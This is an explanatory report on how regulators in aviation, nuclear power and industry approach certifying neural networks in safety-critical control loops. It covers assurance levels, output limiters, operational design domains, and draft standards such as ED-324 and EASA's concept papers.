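# Certifying neural networks in safety-critical control: how large their contribution may be and when they fail

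## What does it mean to certify a learned component?

A control system measures a machine, compares the measurement with the state its operators want, and adjusts the machine to reduce the difference. Such systems hold airliners at altitude, keep chemical reactors near a chosen temperature, and stop cars from skidding. If a fault could kill people, someone has to approve the system before it enters service. For software, that approval has long rested on the assumption that people first wrote down what the program should do, then wrote a program to match.

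Neural networks violate this assumption. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training algorithm sets from examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes this as a move from deduction to induction, because the rules now come from data instead of being written by programmers. Engineers accept this difficulty because networks can do some jobs that conventional code does badly, such as interpreting camera images in poor visibility, and because a compact network can replace a slow calculation.

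### A feedback loop and the places for a network

Take an aircraft's pitch hold, the function that keeps the nose at a chosen angle. (Control engineers call the machine under control the plant, so here the plant is the aircraft.) The pilot asks for 5 degrees nose-up, which is the set-point *r*. A sensor measures the actual angle θ as 3 degrees. The controller takes the difference, *e* = *r* − θ = 2 degrees, and commands the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. A simple rule for the command *u* is

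*u* = *K*ₚ*e* − *K*ᵈ*q*

where *q* is the rate at which the nose is already rising and the two *K*s are fixed gains that engineers choose. With *K*ₚ = 1.5 and the nose still, the elevator moves 3 degrees. The nose rises, the sensor takes a new reading, and the calculation runs again many times a second.

The controller and aircraft form a closed loop, in which each affects the other. A wrong command changes the input the controller receives a moment later. A program that labels photographs is easier to judge in this respect, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next one.

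The rule above is a baseline controller, meaning it can fly the aircraft without a network. A network can be added to the control loop in several places. The most drastic option is to replace the rule, so that *u* = *N*(*x*), where *x* is everything the sensors measure. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) can find highly effective controllers for complex machines, but these controllers may behave unstably and cause crashes.

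A less drastic design keeps the baseline controller and has the network add a correction, *u* = *u*_baseline + *u*_network. A network used this way is a residual policy. A limiter, which takes only a few lines of conventional code, can clip the correction before it is added.

In the remaining places, the network adds nothing to *u* directly. It can model the plant inside the controller. Conventional code supplies several candidate commands, the network predicts where each would take the aircraft, and the code picks the best. The network can also choose the set-point. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a function close to this from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, in which a small network recommends a cruising altitude and a pilot decides whether to take the advice. Finally, the network can estimate the state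 on which the controller acts. If it infers the pitch angle from a camera and reads 2 degrees low, the baseline controller holds the nose 2 degrees too high while its own error signal reads zero.

In that last case, the network only supplies a measurement, so a limiter on its term in the sum has nothing to clip. The neural contribution therefore has to include any part of the output that would change if the network were absent, and engineers can measure its size in more than one way.

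### Frozen and adaptive models

Wherever the network is used, an approving authority will want to know whether its weights can still change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves civil aircraft designs, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI on this basis. Learned AI is trained beforehand and stays fixed in operation, so the aircraft carries the version that engineers assessed. The manufacturer may retrain the network on recorded flight data and issue an update, but every new version needs its own assurance.

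Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulation, such as recurrent certification.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then frozen counts as learned AI in the FAA's sense, but much of the published advice is narrower. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), covers only static networks trained offline by supervised learning (from examples labelled with the correct answers), which excludes such a controller.

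Caution about adaptive control is older than the current interest in neural networks. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviewed five decades of research, found no commercial deployment of truly adaptive flight control, and blamed certification. Gain scheduling, however, had reached service. The controller looks up its gains according to the flight condition, so its behaviour changes, but engineers can inspect the schedule beforehand. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, still found no adaptive systems in civil aviation, although industrial plants and missiles used them. They trace the difficulty to the premise of safety assurance that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. NASA engineers also raise a practical concern about stability. They call adaptive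 control inherently non-robust, meaning that it copes poorly with anything its designers left out of the model, and cite the crash of the X-15 research aircraft.

### Certification, licensing and the assurance case

Tambon and colleagues take certification to be a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. An aviation authority certifies a type of aircraft, and its approval of the design applies to every aircraft built to it. In the nuclear industry, the usual term is licensing, which also ties permission to an operator and a site. A regulator allows a particular company to run a particular reactor under stated conditions.

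Either way, the applicant must persuade somebody, and can do so with an assurance case, a structured argument in which each safety claim rests on evidence and on reasoning that connects the two. The National Academies cite the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that calls for such an argument. For the pitch hold, the top claim might be that no fault in the network can lead to loss of the aircraft within the declared flight conditions. Two smaller claims could support it, that the limiter always clips the network's term and that the baseline controller can always overcome what the limiter lets through. Test records and stability analyses would support those. A reviewer can then challenge the evidence or the reasoning, or object that the argument omits a hazard.

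Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance for the cruising-altitude network. The method is recorded in an approved "issue paper", which the FAA uses to settle novel questions project by project. The function only gives advice, and both parties chose it because little could go wrong. Tambon and colleagues had concluded from a review of 217 papers that no certification method existed for machine-learning software, which is no longer quite right.

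### Severity, probability and assurance levels

The rest of the certification process depends on how much could go wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a failure condition by its effect on the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, taking account of the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events. One or more failures or errors may cause it. For example, a loss of pitch control during landing is a failure condition, and the failure that causes it might be a jammed valve.

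The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a different permitted frequency for each. Each class also corresponds to one of five assurance levels, which determine how rigorous development must be.

| Class | Effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
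| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | order of 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation needed) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

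The strictest figure comes from dividing an overall safety objective among individual failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is divided equally among them, each gets 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition that just meets the target has about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

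Besides meeting the numerical target, a design must satisfy the FAA's requirement that no single failure be catastrophic. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely that seems. An unprotected network with sole command of the elevator would have trouble meeting this requirement no matter how accurate it was, because the computer that runs it can break.

It is unclear how to classify a network's mistake in this scheme. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. It treats errors, including mistakes in requirements or design, as possible causes of failures but not as failures themselves. When a frozen network gives a bad output on sound hardware, nothing has broken, since the same input would have produced the same output on the first flight. The mistake looks much more like a design error than a worn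 bearing, and chance only affects how often the aircraft encounters that input.

The FAA relies on development assurance to address errors in complex systems. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes, and its rigour depends on how severe the possible effects are. Certifying a network therefore depends mostly on the assurance level.

The required level depends on how the network is used, not on the network itself. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues study a system that reads airport signs from a camera. If it only shows the signs to a pilot, who keeps watching the runway, level D is enough. If it triggers a warning or automatic braking, it needs level C. If it feeds a system that taxis the aircraft on its own, it needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. Aviation guidance so far excludes networks from uses at the top of this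 scale.

A system's architecture can lower the level each component has to meet. In their level C version, Dmitriev and colleagues run two networks with different designs, training data, programming languages and developers. A conventional safety monitor marks the output invalid when the networks disagree by more than a set amount. By their analysis, each network then needs to meet only level D. This argument depends on the networks not making the same mistakes, which is why the researchers made them so different.

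### The operational design domain

All of these claims hold only under stated conditions. A component's operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For a learned component, Agogino and colleagues define it as a description of the input space for which engineers design the component's behaviour. For the pitch hold, it would give ranges for variables such as airspeed, altitude and weight, much like the flight envelope that *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses as its example.

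Dmitriev and colleagues set unusually concrete data requirements for the sign reader. They require images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, taken from 10 to 16 metres away, with further bands for camera height and sideways offset. Multiplying the categories gives 1,296 combinations. An assessor can check whether the data contain images for each combination, but could not do so for every possible image.

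A declared domain gives only limited assurance, though. An aircraft can be within the declared range for each variable and still be flying in a combination of conditions, such as fast, low and heavy, for which there were few training data. The National Academies point out that data never specify every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the network behaving smoothly between the examples. They add that checking whether a machine is inside its domain may itself need a learned component. For example, a car that should drive itself only in clear weather has to recognise fog. Developers in Europe have also had little help in writing these declarations. The European aviation regulator's guidance makes the concept central without explaining how to define a domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular format.

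### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Conventional airborne software reaches its assurance level largely through two linked checks, traceability and structural coverage. For traceability, engineers connect each requirement to more detailed requirements and those to the code, in both directions, so that every line of code can be traced to a requirement. For structural coverage, they run tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that the tests miss points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or something that should not be there. According to guidance quoted in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), one purpose of coverage is to help demonstrate the absence of unintended functions. NASA requires 100 percent coverage of safety-critical code on similar grounds, since each untested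 line is an unknown risk.

Traceability fails first. The FAA observes that a large network may contain thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and that nobody can trace them to a higher-level requirement. For example, no requirement determines whether a particular weight should be 0.83 or 0.79. Engineers can still use ordinary methods to show that the code on the aircraft computes the trained function faithfully, but not that the trained function is the right one. Dmitriev and colleagues rebuild part of the missing link by treating the datasets as the high-level requirements and tagging each image with the condition it covers. This ties the data to the written requirements but leaves the weights as opaque as before.

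Coverage fails in a stranger way, by succeeding at once. Each layer of a typical network computes

*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the layer's input, *W* and *b* hold the weights, and σ is a fixed simple function. The code for this is a loop of multiplications and additions. It has no separate branch for fog or for a steep climb, so any input at all runs every line. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100 percent coverage.

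In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100 percent line coverage on all fifteen networks tested. Their neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test drives above a threshold, never exceeded 34 percent and was between 2.5 and 3.9 percent for the three driving networks. Neuron coverage does separate thin test sets from thorough ones, but it is a poor replacement for line coverage in conventional software. Engineers can trace an unexecuted line of code to a requirement, but an inactive unit corresponds to no requirement and doesn't indicate which flight condition the tests missed.

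The underlying difficulty is that reading a learned component's program does not reveal its unintended behaviour. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* links unintended behaviour in ordinary software to identifiable features, such as particular lines of code. In a learned system, it can emerge from the training data, and an input unlike anything in training can trigger it.

### A bounded contribution and known failure conditions

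A regulator that cannot rely on traceability and coverage can make two other demands. The first is a limit on the network's contribution. Suppose the elevator can travel 25 degrees either way and a limiter holds the network's correction to 2.5 degrees, giving it 10 percent authority. If the network has a hardover failure, in which its output goes to the limit and stays there, the baseline controller still has 22.5 degrees to oppose it. The FAA already lists "designed failure effect limits" among its fail-safe techniques, but warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

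This approach is attractive because the severity of a failure determines the other certification requirements. If the worst effect of a 2.5-degree deflection is minor, the network may need only level D. The limiter then needs the high level, because its failure would give the network full control of the elevator, but it is short conventional code on which the established checks still work. Whether the effect of 2.5 degrees is minor depends on the aircraft and the flight conditions. For example, the same deflection has a greater effect at high speed.

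The manufacturer must also know the conditions in which the network fails. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the network is wrong enough to matter, and a failure condition is the resulting effect on the aircraft. An authority needs to know both and how they are linked. Safety engineers normally start from a list of the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up through the system. But the FAA concedes that a learned component's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". When engineers find a failure region, they can exclude it from the operational design domain, build a monitor that disconnects the network there, or estimate how often aircraft will enter it.

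The less harm a network can do, the less precisely its failure regions have to be known. A rough description of them is enough for a network that can do only minor harm, but for one with full command of the elevator, the description must be accurate enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

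## What do aviation authorities require?

Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has yet adopted a binding rule for neural networks. The FAA settles each case with the applicant. EASA is building a general framework in stages, and an industry committee is drafting a technical standard to go with it. An applicant who wants to put a network into the pitch hold must therefore work from guidance, proposals and drafts. These cover different kinds of learning, but so far they exclude networks from the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

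### European guidance and its legal standing

EASA's concept paper gives the fullest account of what the agency is likely to require once it makes rules. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists a person (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2). Meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval, and EASA does not yet regard them as definitive guidance. The agency can still apply them to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how it will handle an unusual feature of a design. FAA issue papers serve much the same purpose, so for now both authorities decide case by case.

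EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules, partly because the EU's AI Act obliges it to bring the Act's requirements into aviation law. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, starts from Issue 02, so the objectives in Issue 02 give a fair idea of what the rules will contain.

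EASA's proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* lists reinforcement learning among later extensions. A controller trained by trial and error in a simulator therefore falls outside the proposal, even if its weights never change in flight.

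The notice is also some way from becoming law. Comments closed in March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general text to individual fields of aviation.

EASA described two deliberate restrictions in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. The agency will at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and it will not permit learning in service. A manufacturer can retrain a network on the ground and release it as a controlled change, while monitoring the fleet for declining performance. Some pilots think the framework allows too much. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that it would caution against any rules that might grant AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings.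 On that view, a residual policy with 10 percent authority over the elevator would be objectionable whatever its failure rate.

### The W-shaped process

EASA uses learning assurance to address the loss of traceability. The applicant must show that errors in the data and training have been found and corrected, and that the model works on inputs that were not in its training data.

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other, testing the code and the assembled system against those requirements. EASA adds a second V to make a W. In the first half of the W, engineers train and check a model, and in the second half they put it on the aircraft and check it again. EASA also uses the W as the frame of reference for MLEAP, its research project on how to satisfy the objectives.

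Suppose a manufacturer has a slow optimisation program that calculates ideal elevator corrections, and wants a small network to reproduce its answers in real time. The process would run roughly as follows.

1. **Requirements.** System engineers decide what the network must do and how accurately. They also write its operational design domain, with ranges for airspeed, altitude, weight and so on.
2. **Data management.** The team runs the optimiser across the domain and records its answers. It checks that the records are correct and representative, then divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
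3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the team chooses the type of network, the training algorithm and the measure of error. It also states how well it expects the network to generalise.
4. **Training.** The algorithm sets the weights from the training set. The team uses the validation set to compare candidate networks and pick one.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** The team measures the chosen network on the test set, which has played no part in the earlier choices, and checks how it responds to disturbed or unusual inputs.
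6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the trained model into a form that the flight computer can run. They may shrink it or store its numbers with fewer digits.
7. **Verification of the implemented model.** The team repeats the important checks on the converted model and the target hardware.
8. **Verification of data and requirements.** Reviewers check independently that the data were sound throughout, and the team tests the finished component against the requirements from the start of the process.

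Steps 5 and 7 are both needed because the network on the aircraft differs slightly from the trained one. For example, if engineers store a correction between −2.5 and +2.5 degrees as an 8-bit number, it can only change in steps of about 0.02 degrees. These steps may be harmless, but in a feedback loop they can also cause a small, persistent oscillation around the set-point, which nobody would see by testing the original model.

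The process leaves most technical choices to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes will meet its objectives. This gives applicants freedom, but they can't know in advance whether their evidence will be enough.

### Generalisation, robustness and explanation

Among its objectives for the trained model, EASA asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network may perform across its whole domain than it did on the available data. For a network that is already fixed, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. Let *R̂* be the share of *n* test cases on which the network errs and *R* its true error rate over the domain. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

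*R* ≤ *R̂* + √( ln(1/α) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 test cases and α = 0.001, the added term is about 0.019. A network that gets 0.5 percent of the test cases wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 2.4 percent, at 99.9 percent confidence.

The inequality holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and both conditions are hard to meet for a controller. Readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an hour of flight supplies far fewer independent cases than readings. The network's commands also affect where the aircraft goes next, so a poor network can steer it towards inputs that are rare in the test set. The bound is evidence, but it is far from the figure an authority wants. Safety targets are written in failures per flight hour, and a 2.4 percent error rate per reading does not translate directly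 into that unit.

EASA treats small disturbances and adverse conditions separately. It calls a trained model stable if nearby inputs give nearby outputs. In symbols, for chosen tolerances δ and ε,

‖*x* − *x*′‖ < δ implies ‖*N*(*x*) − *N*(*x*′)‖ < ε

For the elevator network, stability might mean that a one-knot error in the airspeed reading never changes the correction by more than a tenth of a degree. Robustness concerns harsher cases, such as a failing sensor or an input at the edge of the domain. A network can be stable over nearly all its domain and still respond badly to a frozen airspeed reading, so the applicant has to check both. Neither property establishes that the aircraft and the network together will settle down, because even a smooth controller can overcorrect.

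Issue 02 has one set of explainability objectives for developers and post-event investigators, and another for people using the system in operation. The operational objectives suit an adviser much better than an inner-loop controller, because a pilot can ask why a system recommends climbing to 37,000 feet and then decline, but nobody can consider the reasons for fifty elevator corrections a second. For the pitch hold, the more useful requirement is that the system monitor whether its inputs remain within the operational design domain, in their distribution as well as their individual ranges. Checking the distribution would address the case where the aircraft is fast, low and heavy at once.

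### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

The newest European text, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, goes further towards learned control. EASA released it in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

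An unsigned summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm (2026)*, explains the levels. At Level 1, a person makes every decision. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but the person keeps full control and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, with a human safeguarding it remotely (3A) or no human involved (3B).

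The right level for a residual policy on the elevator is not obvious. Level 1 is ruled out because the policy acts without the pilot's approval. If the pilot can disconnect it, Level 2 seems to fit, although being able to "override at any moment" would help little against a fault that pitches the aircraft in half a second near the ground. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same network would probably fall under Level 3, even with identical weights and elevator travel.

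For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the biggest change is in what counts as data. The network has no fixed set of labelled examples, because it generates its own experience by acting in a simulator. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA now asks for evidence about the "scenarios" that shape a model, as well as about training data and knowledge bases. The applicant would have to show that these are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model can handle situations it didn't encounter in training. Much of this evidence would depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator makes turbulence too weak, every scenario will contain that error, and adding more scenarios won't fix it.

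EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. The same summary describes EASA's aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, with the declared domain replacing the missing trace from requirement to code. The applicant can then at least show that the network acted within conditions for which there is evidence. For Level 3 operations, EASA also proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent system supervises in place of an attentive human, so part of the safety case depends on that system instead of the network.

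For applicants, these documents indicate only the likely direction of regulation. Proposed Issue 03 isn't binding, and NPA 2025-07 does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

### The draft industry standard

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards for detailed procedures. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are jointly writing one for machine learning, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. Their committee was formed in 2019 and includes manufacturers, regulators and universities.

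ED-324/ARP6983 adds a layer between the conventional guidelines for designing the whole aircraft system and those for developing its software and electronics. The new layer covers what the committee calls a machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, defines a constituent as a bounded set of one or more models, plus the data processing they need to run, which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece.

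In the pitch hold, the constituent might contain the trained network and the code that scales its inputs. The baseline controller and the limiter could remain outside it as ordinary software. This boundary determines which parts must meet the new objectives and which must meet the familiar ones.

Draft 7, which the committee presented in August 2025, covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C. A manufacturer must still begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists failure conditions and their severity. If the assessment puts the network at level A or B, the manufacturer can't use the standard. The draft also excludes reinforcement learning, which the committee has put off to a second issue.

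The standard has not been published, and its scope could still change. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning systems is due in June 2027.

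The FAA has objected that the draft assesses the development process more than the model that ends up on the aircraft, which is a more basic problem than the draft's schedule. Process evidence is strong for conventional software, where engineers can trace requirements to code, but much weaker for a trained network. Two training runs with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights can produce networks that have the same average accuracy but fail on different inputs, and a process audit would rate both networks the same.

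SAE International and EUROCAE partly answer the FAA's objection by describing the standard as performance-based, with thresholds that a model must meet. They also hold that a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But a network that meets a 99 percent threshold can still err in 1 percent of cases, and "correct" then means that somebody has accepted those errors. Whether that is safe depends on the conditions in which they occur, and a single score would be the same whether the errors were scattered over harmless cruise conditions or concentrated in the last seconds before touchdown. The FAA's objection therefore seems right for a flight controller, but process evidence is still necessary because contaminated test data would make the score worthless.

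### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and leaves the requirements for a particular product to an issue paper. The leading example is Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, a level D function.

Besides reducing the paperwork, the low level exempted Collins from the two checks that neural networks cannot pass in any meaningful way. DO-178C, the standard behind most airborne software approvals, requires structural coverage only at levels A to C. At level D, it also does not require developers to trace source code to detailed requirements. Collins still had to test the function against its high-level requirements, but a small network can meet that requirement much as any other program can.

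The FAA's agreement with Collins is a precedent for getting a network through an existing system, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work one level up, where both checks apply again. The agreement also concerns a function whose output goes to a pilot with plenty of time to review it, whereas a pitch controller's output gets no such review.

A project-by-project route lets applicants with novel controllers proceed without waiting for a standard. They can propose evidence that fits their design, including evidence about a limiter or a fallback. But each issue paper covers one project, so the next applicant may have to argue the same points again.

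### Criticality matters more than share of output

None of these routes sets a maximum for the neural contribution. The restrictions concern the severity of a failure and the type of learning.

| Document | Standing in autumn 2026 | Learning covered | Limit on criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Machine learning, without reinforcement learning | Restriction expected at levels A and B |
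| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments under review | Supervised and unsupervised | Limited at first |
| EASA, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal; consultation closed | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Depth of scrutiny rises with criticality |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised, frozen | Level C at most |

The European documents use the word "authority" in a different sense from control engineers. EASA told Halldale that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. Authority here means how decisions are divided between person and machine, while to a control engineer it means how far and how fast a component can move an actuator. A network that can deflect the elevator by only half a degree, but does so with no human involved, has a great deal of authority in EASA's sense and very little in the engineer's.

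The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. A network with complete control of the cabin temperature has a 100 percent share of the output, but if the worst result is discomfort, the failure condition is minor and level D is enough. The elevator network has 10 percent authority, but if a sudden 2.5-degree deflection during the landing flare could cause a hazardous loss of safety margin, the function needs level B, and the draft standard excludes it.

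Giving a neural network only a small share of control can help certification, but only if the safety assessment shows that the largest correction the network is permitted to make does little harm even at the worst moment. No authority has named a percentage that would be sufficient on its own.

EASA (2026) comes closest to a different view. Its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators calls for assurance in proportion to the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. An applicant could argue that an aircraft relies very little on a network with a tight limiter. However, EASA illustrates the principle with tools that approved organisations use on the ground, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A limiter set at 2.5 degrees checks only the size of a correction, so it would pass a 2-degree correction in the wrong direction and does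 not verify the network's output in that sense.

### No relief for being a small part

ARP4754, the guideline for aircraft systems, allows components to have a lower level than the function they serve if several independent components must all fail before the failure condition occurs. For example, two independent components can each meet level B where a single one would need level A. Dmitriev and colleagues use this kind of argument to divide a level C sign reader between two dissimilar level D networks.

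EASA's Issue 02 anticipates restrictions at levels A and B, and advises against reducing the assurance level of any item within a machine learning constituent. Under this guidance, a small network inside a level C constituent also needs level C, however little of the code or output it accounts for. EASA intends to revisit the restriction once it has more experience with the technology.

How far this rule reaches depends on where the applicant draws the boundary of a constituent. If the two sign-reading networks and the code that compares them form one constituent, both networks keep level C and the saving disappears. If each network is its own constituent, the rule applies less clearly, and the usual test of independence applies instead. That test is hard for networks to pass because two teams can write different code and gather different images, yet both end up with few examples of a sign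 half covered by snow.

The elevator limiter falls outside the rule more clearly, because it is conventional code outside the constituent and reduces the worst effect that the network can have. The applicant is claiming that the network was never a level C component, rather than asking for a reduced level, and has to prove that claim.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 would let an EASA board lower the required level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The board could never do this for catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not drop below a set minimum.

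This departs from normal certification, which considers what happens when a system fails and gives no credit for accidents it prevents. A traffic detector that spots aircraft a pilot would miss could benefit from this departure, but a residual policy that only smooths the ride or saves fuel could not, even if it is small.

### What authorities have approved

There is no public record of either authority approving a neural network that acts on the flight controls of a civil aircraft. The systems closest to approval in Europe warn or inform the crew. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first to be a runway-overrun alert, followed by a traffic detector. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026.

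Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* reports that EASA has certified a system that keeps recalculating during the approach whether the aircraft can stop in time. This is the kind of product Dubois had in mind, but it can't count as a precedent for machine learning, because the report does not mention a neural network and conventional code can do the calculation. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent milestones still consisted of guidance, proposals and research, with no certified product.

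Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the uses that EASA is studying, which include computer vision for spotting traffic, runways and debris, maintenance support, air traffic management support, and drones that detect and avoid obstacles. Of these, the drones come closest to control. Issue 02 works through a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing, so EASA has considered machines whose movement depends partly on information from a network.

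In many of these designs the network only supplies a measurement, so it has no control output to limit. The first European approvals may therefore settle many questions about data, test sets and operational domains without addressing how large a neural network's contribution to control may be.

Approval is expected later for systems that act by themselves. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any system that humans cannot override before 2050. Those dates come from a planning document that predates much recent progress in AI, and EASA has since proposed specifications for Level 2. A manufacturer that wants a learned pitch controller sooner would have to negotiate approval as an individual project, most plausibly with frozen weights, supervised training and a limiter tight enough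 to keep the worst effect no more severe than "major".

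## What do nuclear, industrial and road-vehicle rules require?

Unlike an aircraft in flight, most reactors and chemical plants can shut down when something goes wrong, so their designers separate control from protection. The control system keeps the process near its set-point. The protection system monitors a few measurements and shuts the process down when one of them crosses a limit. What a developer has to prove about a neural network depends largely on which system contains it.

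### Control and protection in a reactor

In a power reactor, the control system adjusts control rods, pumps and valves to match power output to demand. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling them out raises reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow. If power or pressure climbs too far, the protection system trips (shuts down) the reactor, usually by dropping the rods into the core.

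The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires this division in its General Design Criteria for water-cooled reactors. If a control component fails, the protection system must still meet all its requirements. It must also keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal.

Another of the criteria requires limits on how much and how fast the control system can raise reactivity, so that the worst accident cannot rupture the coolant boundary or prevent cooling of the core. A control engineer would call this a limit on authority. It is set by analysing the accident and applies to the whole control system, so a network that supplied all the rod commands would face the same limit as a conventional controller.

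Rules can be much lighter outside the protection system. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2022) studied digital twins, computer models that run alongside a plant, in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Digital Twins*. They note that regulations differ for safety, important-to-safety and nonsafety functions, and they expect little or no regulatory restriction on components without safety significance. They describe starting with nonsafety systems and building a track record there as one option.

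A network in a nonsafety system can still do harm indirectly. For example, a network that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine might recommend skipping some of the work, causing the turbine to trip more often. Each turbine trip can trip the reactor, so the protection system would have to act more often than its designers intended.

### The nuclear regulators' position

That example comes from *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It sets out principles, and the three regulators describe it as neither requirements nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others can still refuse it.

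The paper sorts uses by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. A system that helps engineers design safety equipment could do great harm, but people have time to check its output. An AI-optimised control algorithm could do as much harm and leaves little time for checking. In the regulators' view, either the AI in that group has to work properly or something more robust has to deal with its failures.

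The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems. They therefore suggest that trust may have to rest on the surrounding architecture. Conventional systems can limit the AI's inputs and outputs, and if every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure may have no consequences. This comes close to endorsing a limiter, but the regulators give no figure for how tight it should be.

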